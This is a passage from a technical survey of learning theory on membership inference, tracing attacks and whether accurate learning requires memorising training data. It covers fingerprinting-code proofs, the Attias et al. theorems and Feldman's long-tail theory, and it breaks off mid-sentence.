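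In *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016) found a class of learners for which privacy and generalisation each imply the other. These learners draw their parameters θ from a Gibbs distribution, with probability proportional to e^(−β · total training loss), where β sets how strongly the learner prefers parameters that fit the data well. Wang and colleagues measure privacy by how much the output distribution changes, on average, when a fresh example replaces a training example. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the output.

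For a Gibbs learner, that logarithm is β times the difference between the model's losses on the two examples, plus a term that averages to zero. The difference in losses is a fresh loss minus a training loss, and its average is the gap. So

average KL divergence = β × gap.

For a fixed β, therefore, narrowing the generalisation gap is equivalent to reducing this kind of leak. This is the closest any result comes to showing that overfitting and tracing are equivalent.

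### Nearly complete tracing with a gap of 0.01

Without a restriction of that kind, the converse fails. The averaging example from the recall game shows this, with n = 100, d = 10,000 and the loss −⟨θ, z⟩. The model's loss averages −0.01 on training examples and 0 on fresh ones, so the expected gap is 0.01. Adding 1 to the loss, which lies between −1 and 1, gives it a range from 0 to B = 2 without changing the gap. The simple attacker of Yeom and colleagues then accuses a training example with probability 0.505 and a fresh one with probability 0.5, so its advantage is 0.005, which looks harmless.

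An attacker who accuses an example whenever the original loss is below −0.005 is the same as the tracer from the recall game, because the loss is minus the tracer's score. It accuses almost all the training examples and almost no fresh ones, so its advantage is almost 1.

Both attackers use the same information, the model's loss on one example. The simple attacker divides the loss by its range of 2, so a difference of 0.01 hardly changes the probability of an accusation. But the losses have a standard deviation of only 0.001 for both training and fresh examples, so the average losses of the two groups are ten standard deviations apart. Tracing depends on the size of this gap relative to the spread of the losses.

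Yueksel gives an inequality that takes the spread into account. Let r be the root-mean-square difference between the losses on the two candidates of a pair, and let I be the average number of bits that such a difference reveals about the pair's hidden bit. Then I is at least

gap²/(2 ln 2 · r²).

In the averaging example, r is about 0.0101 and the inequality guarantees a leak of at least 0.7 bits per pair, out of a possible 1. Sefidgaran and colleagues quote a version of the CMI bound for convex Lipschitz losses that uses the range of the losses instead. On the unit ball, it becomes gap ≤ √(8 · CMI/n). This version is also correct, but for a gap of 0.01 it guarantees a leak of only about 0.00002 bits per pair.

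Shrinking the gap further does not prevent tracing if the dimension grows with n. With d = 100n, the averages stay ten standard deviations apart for every n. With a million training examples, the gap would be one millionth, and the tracer would still identify almost all of them. Yueksel's measurements show the same pattern for averages and logistic regression with d = 64n. Between n = 50 and n = 3,000, the average's gap shrinks about fiftyfold, but the loss differences reveal about 0.9 bits per pair throughout.

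In Yueksel's setting, the models are linear predictors in the unit ball, and every proper learner has a gap of at most 4L/√n, where L bounds the slope of the loss. This holds even for a learner designed to leak its training data, so a small gap is no evidence about what a proper learner in this setting has retained.

The averaging example also shows why the equivalence for Gibbs learners depends on a fixed β. Suppose we add ½‖θ‖² to the loss and let θ be any list of d numbers. A Gibbs learner then returns the average of the training examples plus random noise with variance 1/(βn) in each entry. The noise is independent of the data, so the gap is 0.01 for every β. With β = 1, the noise gives the tracer's score a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is too large for the tracer to detect a signal of 0.01, and the KL divergence is only 0.01. With β = 10,000, the noise contributes a standard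 deviation of only 0.001, so the tracer still identifies nearly every training example, and the KL divergence is 100.

A small generalisation gap does not rule out tracing, because the gap compares only the average loss on training examples with the average loss on fresh ones. According to *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023), the accuracy of the best attack depends on the distance between two whole distributions, that of the model together with a training example and that of the model together with a fresh one. If these distributions are close, the average loss must be nearly the same under both, so a model that doesn't leak has a small gap. But the average losses can also be nearly equal when the distributions hardly overlap, and then an attack can succeed despite the small gap.

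### Leaks without overfitting

Yeom and colleagues had already shown that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. They proved that it isn't necessary with a training algorithm designed to leak membership. For each training example, the algorithm uses a secret key to generate a random-looking input and label, and adds them to the training set. An attacker with the same key can generate the input for any suspected example, query the model with it and check whether the model returns the matching label. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs.

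They tried this with three keys on the same three sets of images. Test accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points, and the attacker's advantage was at least 0.98 for large enough networks. The gap between training and test accuracy was below 0.02 on MNIST and at least 0.8 on CIFAR-100, yet the attacker did almost equally well on both.

This settles the logical question, but one could reasonably reply that honest developers don't plant secret keys in their models. The averaging example is harder to dismiss because it uses an ordinary learner that wasn't designed to reveal anything. Neural networks can also leak without sabotage. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) describes attacks on well-generalised models that look for outliers, which are records with an unusual influence on the model. It argues that reducing overfitting removes some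 of the noise a record introduces but can't remove all of the record's influence, particularly if the model needs that record to predict well.

A model can reveal its training examples even when the generalisation gap is negative, meaning that its error is higher on those examples than on fresh ones. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study linear regression problems in which one useful direction is mixed with many irrelevant ones. In some of these problems, a model built from the training examples can predict well only if it fits those examples badly. Their simplest case has one training example, 100,000 irrelevant directions and a useful direction with 1,000 times the variance of each of the others. The best step size gives a mean squared error of 0.09 on fresh examples, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. On the training example, the model predicts about 92 when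 the correct answer is 1, a squared error of over 8,000. An attacker looking for low losses would miss this example, but could find it by looking for unusually high ones. The training example is stylised, but they report that the effect persists when training and test data come from the same distribution.

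## The view that accurate learning requires memorisation

In high dimensions, a tracer can identify almost every example used to compute an average. Other learning methods cannot always avoid this without losing accuracy. Attias and colleagues proved that for some convex problems, any learner that is accurate on every data distribution reveals many of its training examples on at least one of them. The proof is based on a method for catching people who sell pirated copies.

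### From pirated copies to published statistics

Boneh and Shaw introduced fingerprinting codes in 1995. Suppose a distributor sells n copies of a film and hides a different string of d marks in each, where every mark has two possible versions. A buyer who leaks an unaltered copy is easy to identify, but a group of buyers can make tracing harder by comparing their copies, finding the positions where the marks differ and mixing the versions there. They can't find the positions where all their marks agree, so the pirated copy still carries the shared mark at those positions. A fingerprinting code is a set of strings with a tracing procedure that identifies at least one member of the group from any such copy and almost never accuses an innocent buyer.

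Tardos later constructed codes whose length d grows as n² times a logarithm, which is the shortest possible up to a constant factor. His method picks a secret random bias for each position, then tosses a coin with that bias for every buyer. The pirates can learn about the biases only from their own strings, so their copy is closer to those strings than to an innocent buyer's.

The same reasoning works for a database if we replace buyers with people, marks with yes/no attributes and the pirated copy with published statistics. If everyone in the database has some attribute, an accurate algorithm must publish a figure near 100% for it, which is the same restriction the pirates faced. A tracer can therefore identify somebody in the database from the published figures.

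Voitovych and colleagues credit Ullman (2013) with first using this idea to prove limits on differential privacy. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan showed in 2014 that a differentially private algorithm can't publish d accurate averages unless the database has at least order √d people, ignoring logarithms. The reason is that replacing one person in the database barely changes what a private algorithm publishes, so it barely changes how likely the tracer is to accuse that person. After the replacement the person is an outsider, whom a sound tracer almost never accuses. The tracer would therefore almost never accuse members either, which contradicts its ability to find one.

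Dwork, Smith, Steinke, Ullman and Vadhan (2015) turned the argument into an attack on people sampled from a population, like the participants in the genetic studies that worried Homer and colleagues. In the simplest form of their result, each of n people has d attributes, coded as +1 or −1, and attribute k has an unknown population mean pₖ, drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. An algorithm sees the n people and publishes d estimates, each within a small constant a of the true pₖ. If d is at least of order n² · log(n/ξ), a tracer that knows the means can be ξ-sound over the whole run and still identify order 1/a² of the people on average. This holds however the algorithm produces its estimates, including by adding noise or rounding, as long as they stay that accurate.

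### The fingerprinting lemma

The mathematics behind this result is easiest to see with a single attribute. Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent, each +1 with probability (1 + p)/2 and −1 otherwise, so that their mean is p. The learner returns a number t, which may depend on the examples in any way and may also involve randomness. Write g(p) for the average value of t when the mean is p, and g′(p) for its slope. Then

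E[t · Σᵢ(xᵢ − p)] = (1 − p²) · g′(p).

The proof starts from the probability of a particular training set, which is the product of the terms (1 + p·xᵢ)/2. Differentiating this product with respect to p multiplies it by the sum of the terms xᵢ/(1 + p·xᵢ). Each term in this sum equals (xᵢ − p)/(1 − p²), which can be checked by substituting xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ = −1. So g′(p) is the expectation of t · Σᵢ(xᵢ − p), divided by 1 − p².

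The learner has access to p only through the examples, so its output can vary with p only by varying with the examples. The identity makes this intuition exact. If t is the average of the examples, then g(p) = p, the slope of g is 1, and both sides of the identity equal 1 − p², the variance of one example.

A learner that always returns 0.3 has a slope of zero and reveals nothing, yet it is perfectly accurate if p happens to be 0.3. To rule out lucky guesses of this kind, the lemma averages over many values of p. Let p be uniform between −b and b, and give each value the weight w(p) = (b² − p²)/(1 − p²). The fingerprinting lemma in one dimension is

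E[w(p) · t · Σᵢ(xᵢ − p)] = 2 · E[p · t].

For a fixed p, the left side equals (b² − p²) · g′(p) by the earlier identity. When we average over p and integrate by parts, the boundary term vanishes because b² − p² is zero at both ends of the range. This leaves the average of 2p · g(p), which is the right side. Attias and colleagues take the weighted form from Kamath, Li, Singhal and Ullman (2019). The weight disappears when b = 1.

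The right side measures accuracy, since it is large when t tends to agree with p. If b = 1 and t is always within a of p, it is at least 2/3 − a. The left side is a sum of n scores, one for each training example. A fresh example's score, t·(x − p), averages zero because t is independent of x. In one dimension, the difference between the average scores of training and fresh examples is too small to help a tracer. With n = 100, training examples score about 0.007 on average, while chance moves a single score by about 0.4.

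The scores are then summed over d independent attributes. The lemma applies to each attribute separately, with the data on all the others treated as part of the learner's randomness. The average total score of a training example therefore grows in proportion to d, and is at least d(2/3 − a)/n. The noise in a fresh example's total score grows only as √d. With 1,000 people, 100 million attributes and a = 0.2, a member's score averages at least about 47,000 and the noise is at most 10,000. A member's average score exceeds the noise when d is well above n², which is why n² appears in the theorem.

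The tracer can do better by subtracting the true means from the estimates before computing the scores. This leaves the expected total unchanged, because p · Σᵢ(xᵢ − p) averages zero for every p. It also reduces the noise, from 10,000 to 2,000 in this example, because the noise now depends on the errors t − p, which are at most a. In general, the members' average score is of order √d/(a·n) standard deviations above zero. The plain average has a typical error of 1/√n, so there the score is of order √(d/n) standard deviations above zero, as in the averaging example from the recall game.

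### What Attias and colleagues proved

The result about averages leaves open whether ordinary learning requires memorisation, because it concerns a more demanding task. Estimating all d averages to within a of the truth takes order log(d)/a² examples, which grows with the dimension. In stochastic convex optimisation (SCO), order 1/α² examples are enough in any dimension, and the learner doesn't need a good estimate of any particular coordinate. Such a learner might conceivably succeed without making any of its training examples identifiable.

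Attias and colleagues proved that it can't. They allow the learner to miss its target excess risk with a small failure probability, written η here. Their tracing theorem for convex losses depends on the order in which its parts are chosen:

1. Fix the soundness level ξ. In each dimension there is a convex problem on the unit ball, with a loss of slope at most 1, and there is an efficient tracer for it.
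2. Take any α below a fixed constant, any η below α, and any learner whose excess risk on every distribution is at most α with probability at least 1 − η. The learner uses n examples, where n is of order log(1/η)/α², the optimal number.
3. Let the dimension d be at least of order n² · log(n/ξ).
4. Then there is a distribution on which the tracer is ξ-sound over the whole run and recalls order 1/α² training examples.

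A second theorem covers strongly convex losses, for which learning takes only order 1/α examples. It has the same structure, with these differences:

| | Convex loss | Strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the hard problem | −⟨θ, z⟩ | −⟨θ, z⟩ + ½‖θ‖² |
| Number of training examples | The optimal number, of order log(1/η)/α² | Any number with which the learner reaches α |
| Failure probability η | Below α | At most of order 1/n² |
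| Training examples recalled | Order 1/α² | Order 1/α |

At the optimal sample size, the number of recalled examples matches the number needed for learning, up to logarithmic factors. Attias and colleagues conclude that any sample-efficient learner must memorise a constant fraction of its training set.

The tracer comes before the learner in this list. It uses the same fixed formula for every learner, and from the learner it needs only the finished model, not details of the training method. It also uses the distribution's mean, but Attias and colleagues note that an attacker could instead estimate this from a constant number of fresh examples.

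### Why an accurate model must resemble its examples

The hard problem for convex losses has the same kind of examples as the averaging example, with entries of ±1/√d, and the loss −⟨θ, z⟩. If μ is the mean of z, the population risk is −⟨θ, μ⟩. The best model in the unit ball points along μ and has risk −‖μ‖. An excess risk of at most α therefore means that

⟨θ̂, μ⟩ ≥ ‖μ‖ − α.

So an accurate model has to be correlated with the mean, which the learner doesn't know. The fingerprinting lemma implies that such a model is also correlated with its training examples.

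The distributions in the proof have independent entries. Entry k has a bias pₖ between −12α and 12α and a mean of pₖ/√d. If the biases are drawn uniformly at random from that range, the mean vector μ has a length of about 7α in high dimensions. A learner that ignores its data and returns θ = 0 has an excess risk of about 7α, which is too high for an accurate learner. An accurate learner's output θ must have an inner product of at least 0.85 with the unit vector along μ, so it must point roughly in the direction of μ.

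The tracer's score for an example z is the weighted inner product

s(z) = Σₖ w(pₖ) · θ̂ₖ · (zₖ − μₖ),

with b = 12α in the weight. Summing the lemma over the d coordinates shows that the scores of the n training examples add up to 2⟨θ̂, μ⟩ on average. The average length of μ is at least 4α, so accuracy makes this total at least 2(4α − α) = 6α. The occasional failures of the learner can lower it by at most 4η, which leaves at least 2α if η is no larger than α.

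The tracer accuses an example if its score is at least α/n. A fresh example is independent of the model, so its score averages zero. The weights are at most 144α², so the standard deviation of this score is at most 144α²/√d. When d is large enough, the standard deviation is far below α/n, and by a union bound the probability of any false accusation among n fresh examples is below ξ.

### Why a few examples can't carry all the correlation

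A positive total does not by itself show that the tracer finds many examples, because a few examples might have very high scores while the rest score near zero. Attias and colleagues rule out this possibility by bounding the squared scores.

In a run where the total is 2α, the examples below the threshold contribute at most n × α/n = α, so the accused examples together contribute at least α. Suppose first that the training examples, after subtracting μ, are unit vectors exactly perpendicular to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of their inner products with any model in the unit ball add up to at most 1. A model can have an inner product of 1 with a single example, or 1/√m with each of m examples. The inner products then sum to √m, which is the largest possible sum for m examples.

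The weights multiply these sums by at most 144α², so m accused examples can contribute at most 144α² · √m. Their contribution can reach α only if m is at least 1/(20,736α²), which is of order 1/α². An accurate model therefore has to spread its correlation over many examples.

Real training examples are only nearly perpendicular. Attias and colleagues show that, with high probability, the sum of squared scores is still at most a constant K times its value in the perpendicular case. This bound must hold for all possible models at once, because the learner chooses its model after seeing the examples. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that the number of accused examples is at least the square of their total score divided by the sum of their squared scores. This lower bound is of order 1/α², as in the perpendicular case.

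This argument depends on setting the range of the biases to 12α. With a general range b, accuracy forces a total score of order b, but the weights are of order b², so the same calculation gives order 1/b² examples. A narrower range therefore yields more examples, but b can't be much smaller than 12α, because then a learner that ignores its data would count as accurate. Voitovych and colleagues make the same point about earlier proofs, noting that a proof that combined the fixed range from Dwork and colleagues with a known reduction to SCO would trace only order 1/α examples, although learning takes order 1/α².

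The constants in the proof are very pessimistic. Even if the learner almost never fails, the guaranteed average recall is at most about 1/(830α²). At α = 0.01 this is about 12 examples, whereas learning takes on the order of 10,000. The theorem establishes how recall scales with accuracy, but it cannot be used to predict what share of a particular training set an attacker could identify. Actual leaks can be far larger than the guarantee, as in the averaging example.

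The calculation also gives only a loose guarantee on the probability of success, because it bounds only the average recall. At the optimal sample size, that average can't come from very rare runs, since recall never exceeds n, which is only log(1/η) times larger than 1/α². The tracer therefore achieves recall of order 1/α² with probability at least order 1/log(1/η). The published version's definition of recall requires a probability of at least 1/3, but the preprint revised in July 2024 requires only a constant up to logarithmic factors, which the argument provides. The tracer still beats a dummy that accuses everyone at random, since ξ can be much smaller than this probability if d is slightly larger.

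### The strongly convex case

Adding ½‖θ‖² to the loss makes the excess risk equal to ½‖θ̂ − μ‖², so an accurate model lies within √(2α) of the mean. The biases can now take any value from −1 to 1, and the tracer's score is ⟨θ̂ − μ, z − μ⟩. By the lemma, the training examples' scores total at least 1/3 − 2α − 3η. Since θ̂ − μ has length at most √(2α), m nearly perpendicular examples can contribute at most about √(2α·m) to that total, so m must be of order 1/α. Replacing √(2α) with an error of a in this calculation gives the 1/a² people in the result about averages.

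This theorem also applies to learners that use far more examples than they need. For these learners, the average recall can be a tiny fraction of n, and a few rare runs could account for all of it.

Attias and colleagues deal with this by analysing a modified learner, which trains the original learner and counts the training examples with suspiciously high scores, using one fresh example in place of the unknown mean. If the count reaches (2/α) · log(1/η), it discards the model and returns the average of a random subset of that many examples. The modified learner is still accurate, so the lower bound on average recall applies to it too. But it almost never exposes many more than (2/α) · log(1/η) examples, so its average can't come from a few runs that expose very many. It must therefore expose order 1/α examples with probability at least order 1/log(1/η). In nearly all such runs, the original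 model also exposes at least that many, because the modified learner replaces that model only when it has already exposed a large number.

### Why the hard distribution depends on the learner

In both theorems, the distribution depends on the learner. The stronger claim, that there is a single distribution on which every accurate learner is traceable, is false at the usual sample size.

Suppose somebody proposes a distribution D₀ for this purpose, and let θ₀ be the best model for it. We can build θ₀ into a learner in advance. The learner trains an ordinary model on half of its examples and uses the other half to compare that model with θ₀. It returns θ₀ unless the trained model is clearly better. This learner is accurate on every distribution, because it rejects θ₀ whenever θ₀ does badly, and the comparison takes only order log(1/η)/α² extra examples. On D₀ itself it returns θ₀ almost every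 time, and θ₀ contains no information about the training set because it was chosen before the data arrived. The theorem still applies to this learner, so the learner must memorise on some distribution other than D₀.

The same trick shows why the learner has to be accurate on more than one distribution. If accuracy on D₀ were enough, the learner could return θ₀ without training. But the proof requires accuracy only on the family of distributions with biases between −12α and 12α, and it finds the hard distribution by averaging over that family.

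The dependence on the learner is therefore less troubling, because nobody has to study the learner and design a distribution against it. If the biases are drawn at random and the learner doesn't know them, the average recall is of order 1/α² for every accurate learner. An accurate learner can avoid this level of recall on a particular distribution only if it was prepared for that distribution or a very similar one. The theorem doesn't settle whether real learners have such prior knowledge about real data.

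Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, also observe that, at the standard sample size, the hard distribution has to depend on the learner. They choose this distribution to enable a stronger attack, in which the adversary outputs training examples without first being shown them.

Their basic construction samples a list of n²/c candidates, where c is the failure probability the attacker will tolerate, and makes the data distribution uniform over that list. The attacker runs the tracer on every candidate and outputs those flagged as training examples. With n = 100 and c = 0.01, the list has a million entries, so a false-positive rate of about one in 100 million per candidate would keep the chance of any false positive near 1%. An attacker with such a list can therefore turn a sufficiently reliable tracer into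 a reconstruction attack.

Levi and Dagan extend this to distributions with exponentially many possible examples by grouping the examples into a manageable number of categories and producing one candidate per category. For the linear problem of Attias and colleagues, at the optimal sample size, their attack recovers order n training examples exactly and in polynomial time. The adversary has a lot of help, since it designs the distribution and receives the parameters that generated the data. Still, the result undercuts the argument that memorisation in the sense of tracing is harmless because the attacker must already hold the record.

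### Training on a subset

The number 1/α² is also close to the most that any theorem of this kind could guarantee. A learner with a very large training set can train on a random subset of order log(1/η)/α² examples and ignore the rest. It still reaches excess risk α, and its model contains no information about the ignored examples. Attias and colleagues use this argument to show that their lower bound on conditional mutual information (CMI), which is also of order 1/α² and comes from the same proof, can't be improved by more than a logarithmic factor.

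For a fixed α, therefore, the fraction of traceable examples can fall towards zero as n grows. Suppose a hospital has a million patient records and needs an excess risk of at most 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it could train on about 10,000 of the records, and no tracer could then identify more than about 1% of the patients without also wrongly flagging people whose records are not in the dataset.

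A learner that uses only a small fraction of its data loses accuracy. A million records would allow an excess risk of about 0.001, but a learner must use a constant fraction of them to reach it. At that accuracy 1/α² is a million, so the theorem again guarantees a recall proportional to the size of the training set. The claim that accurate learning requires memorisation is therefore strongest for learners that get as much accuracy as possible out of their data. For other learners, the theorem sets a minimum number of people exposed but puts little constraint on the proportion.

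Subsampling is also a poor defence for the people in the subset, who may be completely exposed. It satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ equal to the fraction of examples used, because replacing one record makes no difference unless the learner picks it. In the hospital example δ is 0.01, whereas the typical value of 1/n² would be one in a trillion.

The theorems also apply only to excess risk. They cannot show that a small generalisation gap requires memorisation, because a learner that ignores its data has no gap and reveals nothing about its training examples. Sefidgaran and colleagues dispute the broader claim that good generalisation requires memorisation.

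### How many dimensions the proof needs

The condition stated above, that the dimension d must be at least of order n² · log(n/ξ), comes from the revised preprint. The published version of the paper requires d to be at least of order n⁴ · log(n/ξ). For 10,000 training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the preprint's condition gives 100 million dimensions and the published one gives 10 quadrillion.

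The gap comes entirely from the bound on squared scores. The published proof ensures that the training examples are nearly perpendicular by bounding the inner product of each pair separately. There are about n² pairs, so each inner product must be at most of order 1/n² to keep their sum bounded. Typical inner products are of order 1/√d, so the proof needs d of order n⁴. The preprint instead treats the examples together as one random matrix and bounds how much the matrix can stretch any vector, which works once d is at least about n/2. Attias and colleagues credit the idea to Sasha Voitovych, who later co-authored the work on tracing in SCO.

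After this improvement, the n² comes only from the need to keep fresh examples below the threshold, and for convex losses even that is more than the argument requires. The preprint bounds the probability of a false accusation by

n · exp(−d / (2 · 144² · α² · n²)),

and then drops the factor α² because α is less than 1. Keeping it gives a condition of order α²n² · log(n/ξ). At the optimal sample size α² is about 1/n, apart from logarithms, so d needs to be only slightly larger than order n. Voitovych and colleagues later proved a tracing theorem with essentially this condition, d at least of order α²n² · log(1/ξ) for a per-example ξ, which is also close to the point where differentially private learners stop being able to match the required accuracy.

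This makes the general theorem consistent with the averaging example, where a tracer also needs d to exceed n by a logarithmic factor. The constants are still very large. With n = 10,000, α = 0.01 and ξ = 0.05, the displayed bound requires about 5 billion dimensions, whereas about a million are enough to trace a plain average of 10,000 examples. Most of that difference arises because the proof has to cover every accurate learner.

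## Arguments that count memorised labels and bits

The theorems of Attias and colleagues count the training examples that a tracer can identify. Other arguments that accurate learning requires memorisation count the labels that the model could not have worked out from the rest of the data, or the bits of information about the training set that the model contains. Most of these arguments concern classification and depend on kinds of example so rare that the training set contains only one of each.

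### Labels in the long tail

For a learner A and a training example xᵢ with label yᵢ, Feldman's measure of label memorisation, or memorisation value, is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[A(S) predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[A(S∖i) predicts yᵢ for xᵢ].

Here S is the training set, S∖i is the same set without example i, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training.

In Feldman's theory, the population is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species against the sky. All members of a subpopulation share a label, which the learner can't predict until it has seen one of them. The learner also doesn't know how common each subpopulation is. In a long-tailed distribution, rare subpopulations together make up a large share of the population, so many of them contribute exactly one example, called a singleton, to the training set.

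One of Feldman's cases, with n = 10,000 training examples and two possible labels, shows why a learner should fit singletons. Half of the population is split among 5,000 common subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half among 50 million rare ones, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. The training set contains about 1,840 singletons from common subpopulations and about 5,000 from rare ones. Fitting a common singleton corrects the model's predictions on 1/10,000 of the population, whereas fitting a rare one makes almost no difference.

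The learner can't tell the two kinds apart, because it has seen one example of each. If it doesn't fit singletons, it has to guess on 18.4% of the population where it could have been right, which raises its error by about 9 percentage points. To avoid this increase, it must memorise all 6,840 labels, including about 5,000 useless ones that it could skip if it knew the frequencies.

In general, the cost of getting a singleton wrong is the expected frequency of its subpopulation, given that it appeared once among n examples:

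τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)],

where p is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The factor p(1 − p)^(n−1) is proportional to the probability of appearing exactly once, and the extra p in the numerator is the probability that a fresh example comes from the same subpopulation. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of singletons that it gets wrong.

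Zipf's distribution is a standard long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are two labels and the learner merely guesses the labels of singletons, its error is 4 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of 8.5%.

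That 8.5% is the error of the best learner with this amount of data. The best model would label every example correctly. Not memorising therefore accounts for only the part of the excess risk that a better learner could have avoided with the same training set.

The argument has several conditions:

- Subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n must make up a substantial share of the population. If every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring singletons costs almost nothing.
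- The other training examples must not determine the singletons' labels, since otherwise the learner could fit those labels without memorising them.
- The model's prediction on a training example must tend to carry over to the rest of its subpopulation. Otherwise one could change an accurate model's predictions at exactly the n training points, so that it fitted none of them, with almost no effect on fresh examples. Feldman shows that nearest-neighbour methods meet this condition if the subpopulations are well separated, and that some linear classifiers meet it in high dimensions.

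Even when some labels are wrong, fitting a singleton's label is still the best choice if that label is more likely than any other to be correct. But memorising a mislabelled example that has many correctly labelled neighbours is unnecessary and can be harmful.

Limiting memorisation therefore increases error, and does so more for some groups than others. A differentially private learner can't have a memorisation value above e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ. Feldman calculates the effect of a looser limit of 0.5 in a problem with ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The limit adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. If one training set combines two groups of these sizes, the same limit reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group.

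The theory also implies that, on long-tailed data, an accurate learner cannot avoid some of the generalisation gap that statisticians would traditionally call overfitting. In the Zipf example with two labels, the best learner fits every training label and has an error of 8.5% on fresh examples. Its gap is therefore 8.5 percentage points, which gives the simple attacker of Yeom and colleagues an advantage of 0.085.

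### Testing the theory on images

Feldman's theory predicts that image classifiers memorise many labels and that each memorised example helps with a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested both predictions in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining the network many times without each image in turn, which would take millions of runs for a set of 50,000 images.

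They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images, using 4,000 networks for MNIST, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each training image was therefore included for some networks and left out for others, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its memorisation value. The difference between the same groups' accuracy on a test image estimates how much the training image influences that accuracy.

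On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but it contradicts the idea that memorised images are mostly junk.

The evidence from individual images is stronger. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised the probability of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15.

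| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorising these training images helped the model classify a small number of similar test images and hardly affected the rest, as the theory predicts for rare subpopulations.

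Some of the benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. Training images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates of the test image or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and in those cases the training and test images usually showed similar but separate scenes.

A bigger limitation is that removing an image takes away everything the network could learn from it, including its label. The experiment shows that these networks benefited from examples they memorised, but the claim that every accurate learner would have to memorise them still depends on the theory.

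Later work has largely accepted the long-tail explanation, with some qualifications. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites as convincing evidence the finding that atypical examples have low consistency scores. A low score means that models trained without the example seldom predict its label. This is not really independent support, because Feldman and Zhang point out that the score is one of the two terms in their estimate of memorisation.

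*SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, stresses that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones both have high memorisation values, so a high value does not show that an example is useful. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

Other researchers have taken the theory beyond image classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested it on language tasks using influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a training example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

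### Storing irrelevant details

A memorised label may take only one bit, but Brown and colleagues showed that an accurate learner may also have to store most of the content of its singletons, including details irrelevant to the task. They measured this with I(θ̂; S | D), the number of bits that a model θ̂ holds about its training set S, excluding anything it has learnt about the data distribution D.

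One of their tasks is a simplified version of text prediction. There are n equally common subpopulations, each with its own reference string of d random bits. A training example gives a subpopulation's number and a copy of its string up to a random point. The label is the next bit. Every copied bit, including the label, has a small chance of being wrong. At test time, the model receives a subpopulation's number and the beginning of a new copy, and must predict the next bit.

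With n training examples, about 37% of the subpopulations appear exactly once. For each of these, the learner has a single imperfect copy, about d/2 bits long on average. Any of those bits could be the answer to a test question, and the learner must produce its model before it knows which one.

The proof turns this into a count of bits. Suppose that the model, when asked about a random position in the copy, fails to reproduce the copied bit with probability γ. Fano's inequality, which relates errors to uncertainty, then implies that someone who has the model and the earlier bits has at most h(γ) bits of uncertainty about the next one on average, where

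h(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1 − γ) log₂(1 − γ).

Summing over the positions shows that the model must hold at least a fraction 1 − h(γ) of the copy's information. As the learner's error approaches the lowest achievable, γ approaches zero and this fraction approaches 1.

An observer who knows the reference strings can predict most of the copied bits but doesn't know where the copying errors are. The learner can't identify the errors from a single copy, so it has to store them along with everything else, although they are useless for prediction.

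For example, with n = 1,000, d = 10,000 and a 5% chance of error per bit, there are about 368 singletons with about 5,000 bits each. The errors add h(0.05) = 0.286 bits of information per copied bit, or about 527,000 bits in total. Brown and colleagues' bound implies that a learner within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest achievable error must hold at least 410,000 bits of irrelevant information. The bound guarantees nothing once the learner's error is about 0.75 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

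In a second task, the examples in each cluster share the values of a few fixed coordinates, and their other coordinates are random bits. The learner must identify a new example's cluster, but a single training example doesn't reveal which coordinates are fixed. Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression and neural networks on artificial data of this kind. An attacker who could only query the model searched for inputs that the model assigned to a given cluster with high probability. On average, this search recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits.

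In both tasks, the subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues admit is a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker results to hold without independence, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't tell which are which.

### One stored example could account for all the bits

A similar result holds in stochastic convex optimisation (SCO). Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved that for any learner that reaches an excess risk of α with n examples, there is a distribution on which its model holds at least of order

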